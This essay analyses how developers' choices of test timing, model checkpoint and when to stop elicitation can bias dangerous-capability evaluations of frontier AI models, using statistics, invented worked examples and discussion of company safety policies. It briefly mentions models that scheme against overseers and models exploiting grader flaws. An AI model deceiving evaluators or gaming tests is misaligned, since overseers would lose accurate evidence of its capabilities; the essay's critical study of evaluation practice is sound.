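# Selective timing, stopping and checkpoint choice in frontier AI capability reports

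## What a dangerous-capability report measures and who decides how

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person do so. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They publish the results in a system card (or model card), a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a policy under which certain levels of ability trigger stronger security and tighter controls on use, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A high score can therefore burden the company that reports it, and that company mostly decides when the tests run, which version of the model the testers get and when they stop trying for a better result.

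### From training run to release

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they train it on examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that graders score highly. By the end, the model behaves as an assistant, works through hard problems step by step and declines some requests.

Throughout this process the developer saves copies of the model's numerical weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Engineers keep many of them for ordinary reasons, such as restarting a crashed run, comparing this week's model with last week's, or branching several variants off the same copy. Before release, "the model" is therefore a family of related files with somewhat different abilities. The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to ship unless something changes. Anthropic explains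 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it generally tests several snapshots during training, then judges the risk from the release candidate together with the trend leading up to it.

Testers often want a variant of the model without refusal training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these "helpful-only" models as answering any request, including harmful ones. A model that refuses to troubleshoot a virology protocol scores zero on that question even if it could have answered correctly, and anyone who steals the weights or finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) could still get the answer.

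Refusals can distort scores substantially. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's 80% warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, a deliberate overestimate because the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. Testing a helpful-only model avoids this guesswork, but that model may come from a different point in training than the model on sale. For several of its biological tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still occasionally refused.

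### Thresholds and what follows from crossing one

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Developers write their thresholds in words. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area of risk. Under this policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

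Nobody can measure such a threshold directly, because no test has a novice build a weapon. Staff instead draw conclusions about the real world from exam questions, simulated planning exercises and expert opinion. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That is a fair description of the science, but it also leaves the company considerable room for judgement after it sees the scores.

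Crossing a threshold can delay a developer's work and use up computing power. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after preliminary tests of the then-unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, with its largest planned run still on hold. The company attributed this partly to Astra's results and partly to a separate hacking incident involving its own systems and the model-hosting firm Hugging Face. It estimated that the new monitoring takes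 roughly a fifth as much computing power as the workloads being monitored.

OpenAI published that unwelcome result early, on preliminary evidence, which shows that developers do not always withhold bad news. The case also gives a sense of what a developer avoids when a score stays below the threshold.

The written consequences used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

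### Ruling danger out and showing a model off

Most published AI test results are meant to show how good a model is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch post of 9 November, reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page presents "the best model for software engineering to date". One success is enough for this purpose, and the developer naturally picks the settings under which the model does best.

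A dangerous-capability test usually has to support the claim that a model could not do something harmful, even for someone who tried hard to make it. The dangerous error is a score that is too low, because the developer may then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. On marketing benchmarks, by contrast, developers are tempted to score too high. Readers who have learned to discount a company's boasts therefore need to question low scores on dangerous-capability tests.

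It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or allowed too few attempts. OpenAI therefore describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound. But the model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR concluded that it would need more and harder tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. METR therefore also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic when it judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

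*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon explaining why the safety results for the o1 model came from an earlier, weaker checkpoint. Progress was fast, he wrote, and such tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off capabilities. He was right about the purpose, but a weaker checkpoint is a bad substitute for that purpose because it may lack dangerous capabilities that the later model has, whereas using it in an advertisement would only have undersold the product.

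The pressure towards a low score also varies by threshold. Once a developer treats a model as over a threshold and has applied the safeguards, it gains little from a low result on that threshold's tests. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, out of caution, and writes that in such cases it may spend less time on whether the model has actually crossed the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, the finding that it falls short of CB-2 therefore matters more than any CB-1 result.

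### How one report comes about

The developer writes the test plan and chooses which dangers it covers. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in November 2025, it found tests for automated AI research at only three of them: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer also sets the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic regards a score as notable once it reaches that average, whereas OpenAI sets its threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A model scoring 25% would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference did not affect the outcome this time, since Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Astra 56% before any adjustment for refusals.

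The next step is access. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house, as is usual, but developers also bring in third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test the model or review the developer's evidence. Five names recur:

- METR studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks without help, above all in AI research; it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to METR.
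- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model deceives its overseers in pursuit of an aim of its own.
- SecureBio works on preventing pandemics and wrote the virology questions just described.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models mainly for risks to national security.

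The developer decides which checkpoint an evaluator receives and how long the evaluator can use it before release, a period called the access window. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) and ten with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, it also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready for public release or intended for it. It provides helpful-only versions and confidential information when it thinks a test requires them, and testers sign non-disclosure agreements. UK AISI could not complete its agentic tests of how well a monitor could oversee Astra, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

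The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. Testers build a harness (or scaffold), the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software the model works with during a test. They also decide how many attempts to allow and how much computing power to use on each. The developer's staff make these decisions for in-house tests, and outside evaluators make their own within the access they have. In a template safety policy, METR explains that elicitation is meant to avoid underestimating the model, and proposes trying several harnesses. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported hacking exercises by whether any of 30 attempts succeeded, while OpenAI allowed 12 attempts. The two companies' percentages therefore can't be compared without noting this difference.

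Scoring often requires judgment. Someone has to decide how to treat refusals, and expert graders disagree. Of the chemists who probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and another gave it zero. Small technical changes also affect scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Opus 5 went from scoring above Mythos 5 (0.59 versus 0.56) to scoring below it (0.55 versus 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable when the models are this far from the threshold but would be less so for a model close to it.

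Once it has the scores, the company decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Outside evaluators supply evidence at this stage but do not make the decision. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over earlier models in biology, but judged "with some uncertainty" that weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement kept it below the CB-2 threshold.

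Last, the developer writes the system card and publishes it with the model. The developer usually sees outside findings before the public does. METR drafted its own summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final wording. OpenAI reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that assess all its models and are not tied to any one release. Each report covers events and models only up to a set date. The August 2026 report describes the company's models and actions as of 15 July.

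### When to test, what to test and when to stop

Three of the decisions in this process can move a reported result without anyone falsifying a number.

Timing is the choice of when to run the tests relative to training, the company's internal use of the model, and release. Early testing gives a developer time to strengthen its safeguards, but the model may keep improving afterwards. METR's (2026) observations in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and the model came out on 9 November.

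Checkpoint choice is the decision about which saved version of the model to test, including whether that version has refusal training. The release candidate is the obvious version to test for a claim about the released model, but it tends to exist only shortly before launch, when little time is left for slow work such as trials with human participants.

Elicitation stops when testers give up looking for a better prompt, a better harness or one more successful attempt. It has no natural end, because another week of work might always turn something up. If testers look at the results so far before deciding whether to continue, they are doing what statisticians call optional stopping. In a test meant to rule out danger, they have an incentive to stop if the score is just under the threshold and to recheck the setup if it is just over. The standard protection in other fields is pre-specification,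 which means writing down the test plan, the stopping rule and the reporting rule before any result is known.

In practice, one decision often determines the others. An evaluator who starts early gets an early checkpoint, and one who has ten business days stops on the tenth, whether or not the score is still rising.

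## How choosing the moment, the version and the stopping point changes a score

A test score is an estimate of what a model can do, and a second run of the same test would usually give a slightly different number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. For tasks marked right or wrong, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between the measured score and the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. If a model truly succeeds on half the tasks in a hypothetical 100-task test, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so a score of 45% or 55% would be unremarkable. Chance raises such a score as often as it lowers it, but the reported figure becomes biased when someone chooses among several scores or decides when to stop producing them.

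### Choosing one of several checkpoints

Suppose a developer runs this invented test on five checkpoints, with a fresh set of 100 tasks for each, and all five have a true score of 50%. The measured scores will roughly follow a normal distribution around 50, with a standard error of 5 points. Among five such scores, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean and the highest is 1.16 above it. The expected lowest score is therefore 50 − 1.16 × 5, or about 44, and the expected highest is about 56. A developer that reports the lowest score understates the model's capability by about six points without altering any result, and a cautious developer that reports the highest overstates it by the same amount.

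The extremes move apart as the number of checkpoints grows. In these invented figures, every checkpoint has a true score of 50%:

| Checkpoints tested | Expected lowest and highest, separate tasks | Expected lowest and highest, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.2 and 52.8 | 47.7 and 52.3 |
| 3 | 45.8 and 54.2 | 46.5 and 53.5 |
| 5 | 44.2 and 55.8 | 45.3 and 54.7 |
| 10 | 42.3 and 57.7 | 43.7 and 56.3 |

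The right-hand column is closer to practice, since a developer would normally give every checkpoint the same tasks. Miller splits the variance of a score into luck in which questions the test contains and luck in how the model answers them on a particular run. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all five scores together, so the first kind of luck no longer separates the checkpoints. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first kind makes up a third of the variance. If the checkpoints also agree on which tasks are hard, the second kind alone gives a standard error of 4.1 points instead of 5.

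Running each task several times further reduces the remaining effect of luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each task six times when measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. With six runs, the expected lowest and highest scores among five checkpoints would narrow to about 48 and 52.

Related tasks have the opposite effect, because a test then contains fewer independent tasks than its length suggests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for this grouping. A hundred hacking tasks built around ten target systems could have the same problem. Scores would then vary more than the table suggests among checkpoints that differ in how well they handle a few of those systems.

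A developer may also mistake noise for evidence that one checkpoint is weaker than another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally able models answering the same 400 questions and compares each of the six pairs at the usual 5% error rate. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. Six independent comparisons would have given 26%, but these overlap because each model appears in three pairs. Among six real models tested on 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after correction for the number of comparisons.

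This can happen without anyone wanting a misleading result. A team might run the danger tests on five checkpoints and ship the one with the lowest score because it wants to release the safest. If the five are equally capable, the team will announce about 44% for a model whose true score is 50%. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer's curse* that in business decisions, the option that looks best will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Using the score from a fresh run of the test on the chosen checkpoint removes this error, since the luck that made its first score the lowest won't reliably repeat.

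Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the earlier paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Suppose two checkpoints have true scores of 40% and 60%, again with a standard error of 5 points. The first will almost always score lower, so the expected lowest score is 40%, that checkpoint's true score. But if the developer releases the second checkpoint, the report understates the released model's score by 20 points, and retesting the first will not reveal the error.

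Developers have picked their highest scores to publish, which suits advertising. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the best result, which systematically inflated their rankings.

### Testing again until the model passes

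Suppose the invented test has a threshold of 44 correct tasks, and a model passes if it scores lower. A model with a true score of 50% should fail, but it will score below 44 about one time in ten. If the developer runs five independent tests and counts a single pass as enough, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵, or 41%. With ten tests, it is 65%.

Ordinary quality control can amount to retesting a model until it passes, even though hardly anyone would write that down as a rule. This happens, even if every repair is justified, when staff look for faults such as leaked answers or a broken grader only after the model fails by scoring above the threshold, and rerun the test after each repair.

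Repeating the test makes it more reliable under a different passing rule. If a model must pass at least three of the five tests, the chance of clearing the dangerous model falls below 1%, and if it must pass all five, the chance is one in 100,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all five tests use the same poor prompt, they will tend to miss the ability together. In the extreme case, all five always give the same result, and the chance of a miss stays at 10% under any of these rules.

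Medical statisticians studied a related problem in trials whose results arrive patient by patient. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe asked how likely repeated testing is to produce a statistically significant result when there is no real effect. A single test at the 5% level gives such a false positive 5% of the time. Their classic result is that five looks at the accumulating data, each at the 5% level, raise the chance to about 14%. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 8% for two looks, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

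Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The figure for accumulating data is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that early looks are also the least stable, since they use only part of the planned sample. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeats the 1969 calculation for coin tosses by simulation. Someone who tests a fair coin for bias after every toss, at the 5% level, will wrongly declare it biased about 17% of the time within 50 tosses and 26% within 150.

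In a dangerous-capability test, wrongly announcing that a model falls below the threshold is like wrongly announcing that a drug works. A team might add tasks in batches of 20, check the total after each batch and stop once the score looks convincingly low. By 100 tasks it would have checked five times. The 14% figure from trials would not carry over exactly, because it counts errors in both directions and only one matters here, but the risk still grows with every check. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed in 1974 that a stricter level of 1.07% at each of ten checks brings the overall rate back to 5%. Stopping boundaries in trials build on the same idea.

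### Stopping while the score is still rising

Averaging many runs reduces the effect of chance, but it can't make up for a poor prompt or harness. Testers improve these over days or weeks, usually quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple invented curve for the score after t working days is

S(t) = 70(1 − e^(−t/8)).

The score approaches 70% without reaching it. It is about 32.5% on day 5, 50% on day 10 and 64% on day 20, and the gap to 70% halves every five and a half days. If the threshold is 60%, setting S(t) = 60 gives t = 8 ln 7, or 15.6, so the model crosses it on day 16. A ten-day test ends at 50%, below the threshold, while the score is still rising by 2.5 points a day.

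METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, but evaluators can't spend all of such a window on elicitation. For a time-horizon test, METR first sets up access to the model and debugs the connection. It then chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of practice tasks and runs the model on a larger, separate set. Finally, it restarts runs that broke and checks whether the model exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. If such work took half of a ten-day window, the invented curve would stop at 32.5.

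METR's separation of practice tasks from scored tasks also guards against one form of optional stopping. Testers adjust the harness on the practice tasks without seeing the final score, so they can't stop adjusting it when that score suits them, though they can still stop too soon.

A tester who records the score along the way can try to estimate the ceiling. On the invented curve, the first five days add 32.5 points and the next five add 17.4, which is 54% as much. If each further five days adds 54% of the previous gain, the total approaches 70%. But an error in a single score can change this estimate a lot. If bad luck lowers the day-5 score by 5 points, the estimated ceiling is 148%, which is impossible. Raising that score by 5 points through good luck gives 56%, which wrongly puts the ceiling below the threshold.

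Real elicitation may not follow a smooth curve either. Scores may stay flat for a week and then jump when someone tries another harness, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that testers have reached the limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tests to a new harness, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old one on the same tasks. The differences nearly vanished on a revised set of tasks. The eight-day constant in this curve is only an illustration, and how much real scores rise with more effort has to be measured.

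### Testing before the model has finished improving

If a model's capability doubles every D months and it is tested L months before release, the result understates the released model's capability by a factor of 2^(L/D). The formula only works for a measure that can keep doubling, which a percentage score can't do because it is capped at 100%.

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an AI agent succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days. Its estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

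METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 47 days before the model's release. If time horizons double every 131 days, they would grow by a factor of 2^(47/131), or 1.28, in that time, so a horizon of ten hours at the test would become almost 13 hours by release. The uncertainty range for that doubling time gives factors from 1.22 to 1.36, and the 89-day doubling time gives 1.44. With a lag of three months, the factor would be 1.62 for the 131-day doubling time and about 2 for the 89-day one.

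This example illustrates the formula and does not measure Mythos 5.2. METR's trend covers successive models from several companies, and a single model may improve faster or slower than the trend during its training. If a developer had finished training before the test, the lag would make no difference, so L should count only the time during which the model is still changing.

A factor of 1.28 also sounds larger than its effect on a typical score. METR fits a curve relating a task's length to the model's chance of completing it. In an invented example, a model succeeds on half of the tasks at its horizon and on 80% of tasks a fifth as long. Raising the horizon by a factor of 1.28 lifts its success on the original tasks from 50% to 55%, and that 5-point gain is about the same as the chance error on a 100-task test. Doubling the horizon lifts success to about 65%. A short lag would therefore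 matter mainly for a model near the threshold, while a lag of several months could hide that a model had passed it by a much wider margin.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

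The doubling time has held up fairly well to rechecking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. This matters less for the lag formula, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. The choice of tasks had a larger effect on the trend. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR revised its task set and re-estimated a smaller group of models.

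An estimate from January may also be too slow for models developed later in the year. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since that month, though the cause was uncertain. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same ratio, which nobody has shown, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 over the 47-day lag. Direct measurement has also become less dependable. METR warns that its task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

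### How the errors combine, and when an early stop is harmless

Several sensible decisions can lower the same score. Suppose a developer tests six weeks before launch to leave time to strengthen its safeguards. With enough elicitation, the released model would score 70%, but each of the five checkpoints available at testing would score 65%. The evaluators have ten days, which on the invented curve is enough to elicit 71% of what a model can do, so the expected score is about 46%. The developer then chooses the checkpoint that looks safest. If each checkpoint was tested on its own tasks, this choice lowers the score by about six more points through chance. The reported score is about 41%, which is below the 60% threshold even though the released model could score 70%.

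Stopping early is much less of a problem once a score has crossed the threshold. On the elicitation curve, the score has already crossed it by day 16, so testers who continued past that day would raise the score without changing the decision under the developer's policy. The crossing might be a fluke, but acting on it would lead only to unneeded safeguards.

This holds only for the threshold in question. Testers who stop once a model reaches OpenAI's High level or Anthropic's CB-1 have learned little about Critical or CB-2. A score from testing that stopped early is also a poor baseline for the next model. If testers stop at 60% this time but continue to the ceiling of 70% next time, an equally capable successor will seem to have gained ten points.

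Stopping a test early, below the threshold, is safe if the model could never have reached the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the ten-day test would have done no harm, because the invented curve never rises above 70%. But the testers can't tell this on day ten, because a model that improves more slowly towards a ceiling of 100% could also score 50% that day, and it would cross 80% on day 24.

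## The case for leaving the choices to developers

Stopping a test early does no harm when the model is far enough below the threshold, and much of the developers' case depends on this. They need to know only that a model is below the threshold, not exactly how capable it is. A low enough score can show this even if it comes from a slightly older version tested with less than maximum effort. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI add that the science is too new for a fixed testing plan, that bad rules also do harm, and that repeated tests during training can reveal more than one test on a set date.

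### Testing a near relative of the released model

Roon, the OpenAI employee who defended the o1 tests in December 2024, argued that their purpose was to certify safety, so an earlier checkpoint would do. OpenAI gave a narrower reason in the o1 system card. It judged that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later changes were "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions. When a former technical employee later called testing intermediate versions bad practice, OpenAI replied that those versions were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*.

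OpenAI applies similar reasoning to families of models in its Preparedness Framework. If it has found a model to be below the High level, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model (distilling means training a new model on the old one's outputs), unless there is reason to think capability has risen significantly.

Developers have a good practical reason to test an earlier checkpoint. With so little time between the end of training and launch, evaluators may learn more from a long look at a nearly finished model. Suppose the released model could score 70%, a checkpoint from some weeks earlier could score 65%, and elicitation follows the invented curve used above for both. Twenty working days with the checkpoint would produce a score of about 60%, while five days with the released model would produce about 32%. The checkpoint's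 score is the better estimate of what the released model can do, because the shorter testing period lowers the score far more than the missing weeks of training do.

The weak point is that the kind of improvement OpenAI considered "incremental", and so too small to require new tests, was large enough to affect the results, according to one of its own employees. Roon, as quoted by thezvi, said o1's scores were low because the tested checkpoint did not follow instructions as well as the released model. Better instruction-following adds no knowledge of virology, but a model that uses its tools correctly will finish more tasks.

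### What the margin has to cover

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI gave a lower bound on o1's abilities, when a claim of safety needs an upper bound. Developers answer this objection with a safety margin. If the score is far enough below the threshold, the true capability should be below it too. OpenAI writes that its assessments allow for what elicitation may have missed, but it does not say how large that allowance is.

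The margin between the reported score and the threshold has to cover chance, what the model learns after the test, what the testers failed to elicit, better harnesses that users will build while the model is on sale, and any gap between the test and the real task. In the combined example above, a model capable of 70% received a reported score of about 41%. Training after the test accounted for 5 points of the shortfall, incomplete elicitation for almost 19, and picking the lowest of five scores for almost 6. The reported score was 19 points below the 60% threshold, a margin that looks comfortable but was about 10 points too small.

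Some of these allowances are easier to justify than others:

- **Chance.** On a 100-task test, a model with a true score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points. A margin of about 8 points (1.645 × 4.9) would keep the risk of clearing it by luck to roughly 5%.
- **Later training.** A developer could run the same test on the checkpoint it examined and on the version it released, for each past model, and use the largest gain as its allowance. If the next model resembles the earlier ones, the chance that its gain breaks the record after n releases is 1/(n + 1). Four past releases leave a 20% chance, and it takes 19 to bring it down to 5%.
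- **Elicitation.** Nobody observes the ceiling, so the developer would have to compare its scores with the best that anyone obtained from the same model months later.

The 19 releases would span several changes in training methods, so it would be doubtful that the next model resembles them. Still, developers have the data for a first estimate, and publishing that estimate would replace "nearly identical" with a number that others could dispute.

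For some dangers, the margin is already gone. When Anthropic replaced its old policy in February, it explained that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low (Anthropic, 2026). Developers respond by applying the safeguards without settling whether a model has crossed the line, as Anthropic did for known types of weapons.

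That is a sensible policy where the safeguards are affordable. It helps much less at the higher thresholds, where protections cost far more and a developer has more reason to want a finding of "not yet". For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. Opus 5 did about as well on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field. The margin was a matter of expert judgement, which readers could not convert into a score.

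### Tests that go out of date

Anthropic's second reason for flexibility is that it doesn't know which tests will matter. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to name the deciding evaluations in advance. It recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety, choosing evidence that suits the model and the danger.

Anthropic's experience with its earlier policy supports this. The company found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models came close to a threshold, and no one could say whether they had passed it. Anthropic backed a large laboratory trial to get better evidence on biology, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. If a plan had made this trial decisive, the answer would have come late and applied to an older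 model.

OpenAI has a related worry about speed. Because it releases models more often than it used to, it relies on automated tests that it can repeat for each model, and it checks them with slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. It still sets warning scores for the automated tests in advance. A company can therefore fix some parts of its plan in advance even when progress is fast and it leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment", as OpenAI does.

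However, if the automated scores stay below their warning levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. It can order a deep dive whenever it wants more evidence, but a low score doesn't oblige it to. A harness fault that produces a high score is therefore more likely to be found than the dangerous kind, which produces a low score.

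Fast-moving science gives developers a strong reason to rewrite the tests between models, but less reason to leave the version and the stopping point open once testing has begun, since the field won't change much in those two or three weeks. Defenders can fairly answer that the model may also behave unexpectedly, for example by refusing half the questions or exploiting a flaw in the grader, and that staff need to be free to respond. The same freedom would let staff respond to an unwelcome score, and an outsider could not easily tell which they were responding to.

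Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. Its position is thus that developers should choose the methods and third parties should judge the results, whereas at present developers do both.

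### What rigid promises cost

Holden Karnofsky (2026) makes the fullest argument against binding rules in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of its new policy. Writing for himself, he says he wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". His concern for business is practical, because he expects rules that impose a heavy burden for a modest gain in safety to fail in three ways.

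Commitments take up the time of the people who care most about safety, because they often do the work that the rules create. Commitments also encourage "goodharting", in which staff who find a requirement unreasonable satisfy its letter and forget its purpose, and they provoke a backlash against safety work in general. A commitment is meant to make it harder to do the wrong thing later, but if the people who wrote it misjudged the future, it makes it harder to do the right thing. Karnofsky now thinks that good commitments are harder to write than he once believed.

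Karnofsky's evidence is mostly from inside Anthropic. The old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses. He believes the company would not have achieved this without the requirement, because the work needed many teams with other priorities, but he is unsure whether it deserved so much effort. The security requirement had more mixed results. It led staff to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but fears that broader, duller security work suffered. The next level up seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without something close to a pause. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial.

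Most of this concerns safeguards and pauses, and it applies only partly to model testing. A promise to test a named version for a stated number of days is far easier to keep than a promise to keep out a foreign intelligence service. By Karnofsky's own standard of achievability, it is a better candidate for a firm commitment than the ones he regrets. But a company could still comply in letter only. If it must test for 20 days, it can spend most of them rerunning a mediocre prompt instead of looking for a better one.

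One objection to the new policy is that it requires documents without requiring good ones, so companies might publish perfunctory reports. Karnofsky agrees that the text does little to prevent this, but he expects outsiders to compare the reports and shame the weaker companies into improving. Some readers wanted rules that would work even at a company where nobody cared about safety. He replies that nobody understands risk assessment well enough to write such rules, and that these policies have always depended on some people inside the company taking them seriously. Others object that a promise is worthless if the company can revise it at any time. He answers that this revision took a year of effort.

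A critic who commented at length on the essay regards the change as a broken promise, because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The critic had also warned that the higher security standards were unachievable, so the two men largely agree that the commitments were badly chosen. They disagree about how much trust the company can ask for after dropping them.

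Giving developers flexibility in testing means trusting them with every choice. The year of effort that Karnofsky describes shows how hard it is to change a written policy, but a developer can switch checkpoints or decide when to stop elicitation without that effort if the policy doesn't mention either.

### Watching the model through training

Developers can also argue that they would learn less from a single fixed test than they do now. Anthropic bases its verdict on the release candidate and on the trend across earlier snapshots. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, when it expects the result would not change its assessment.

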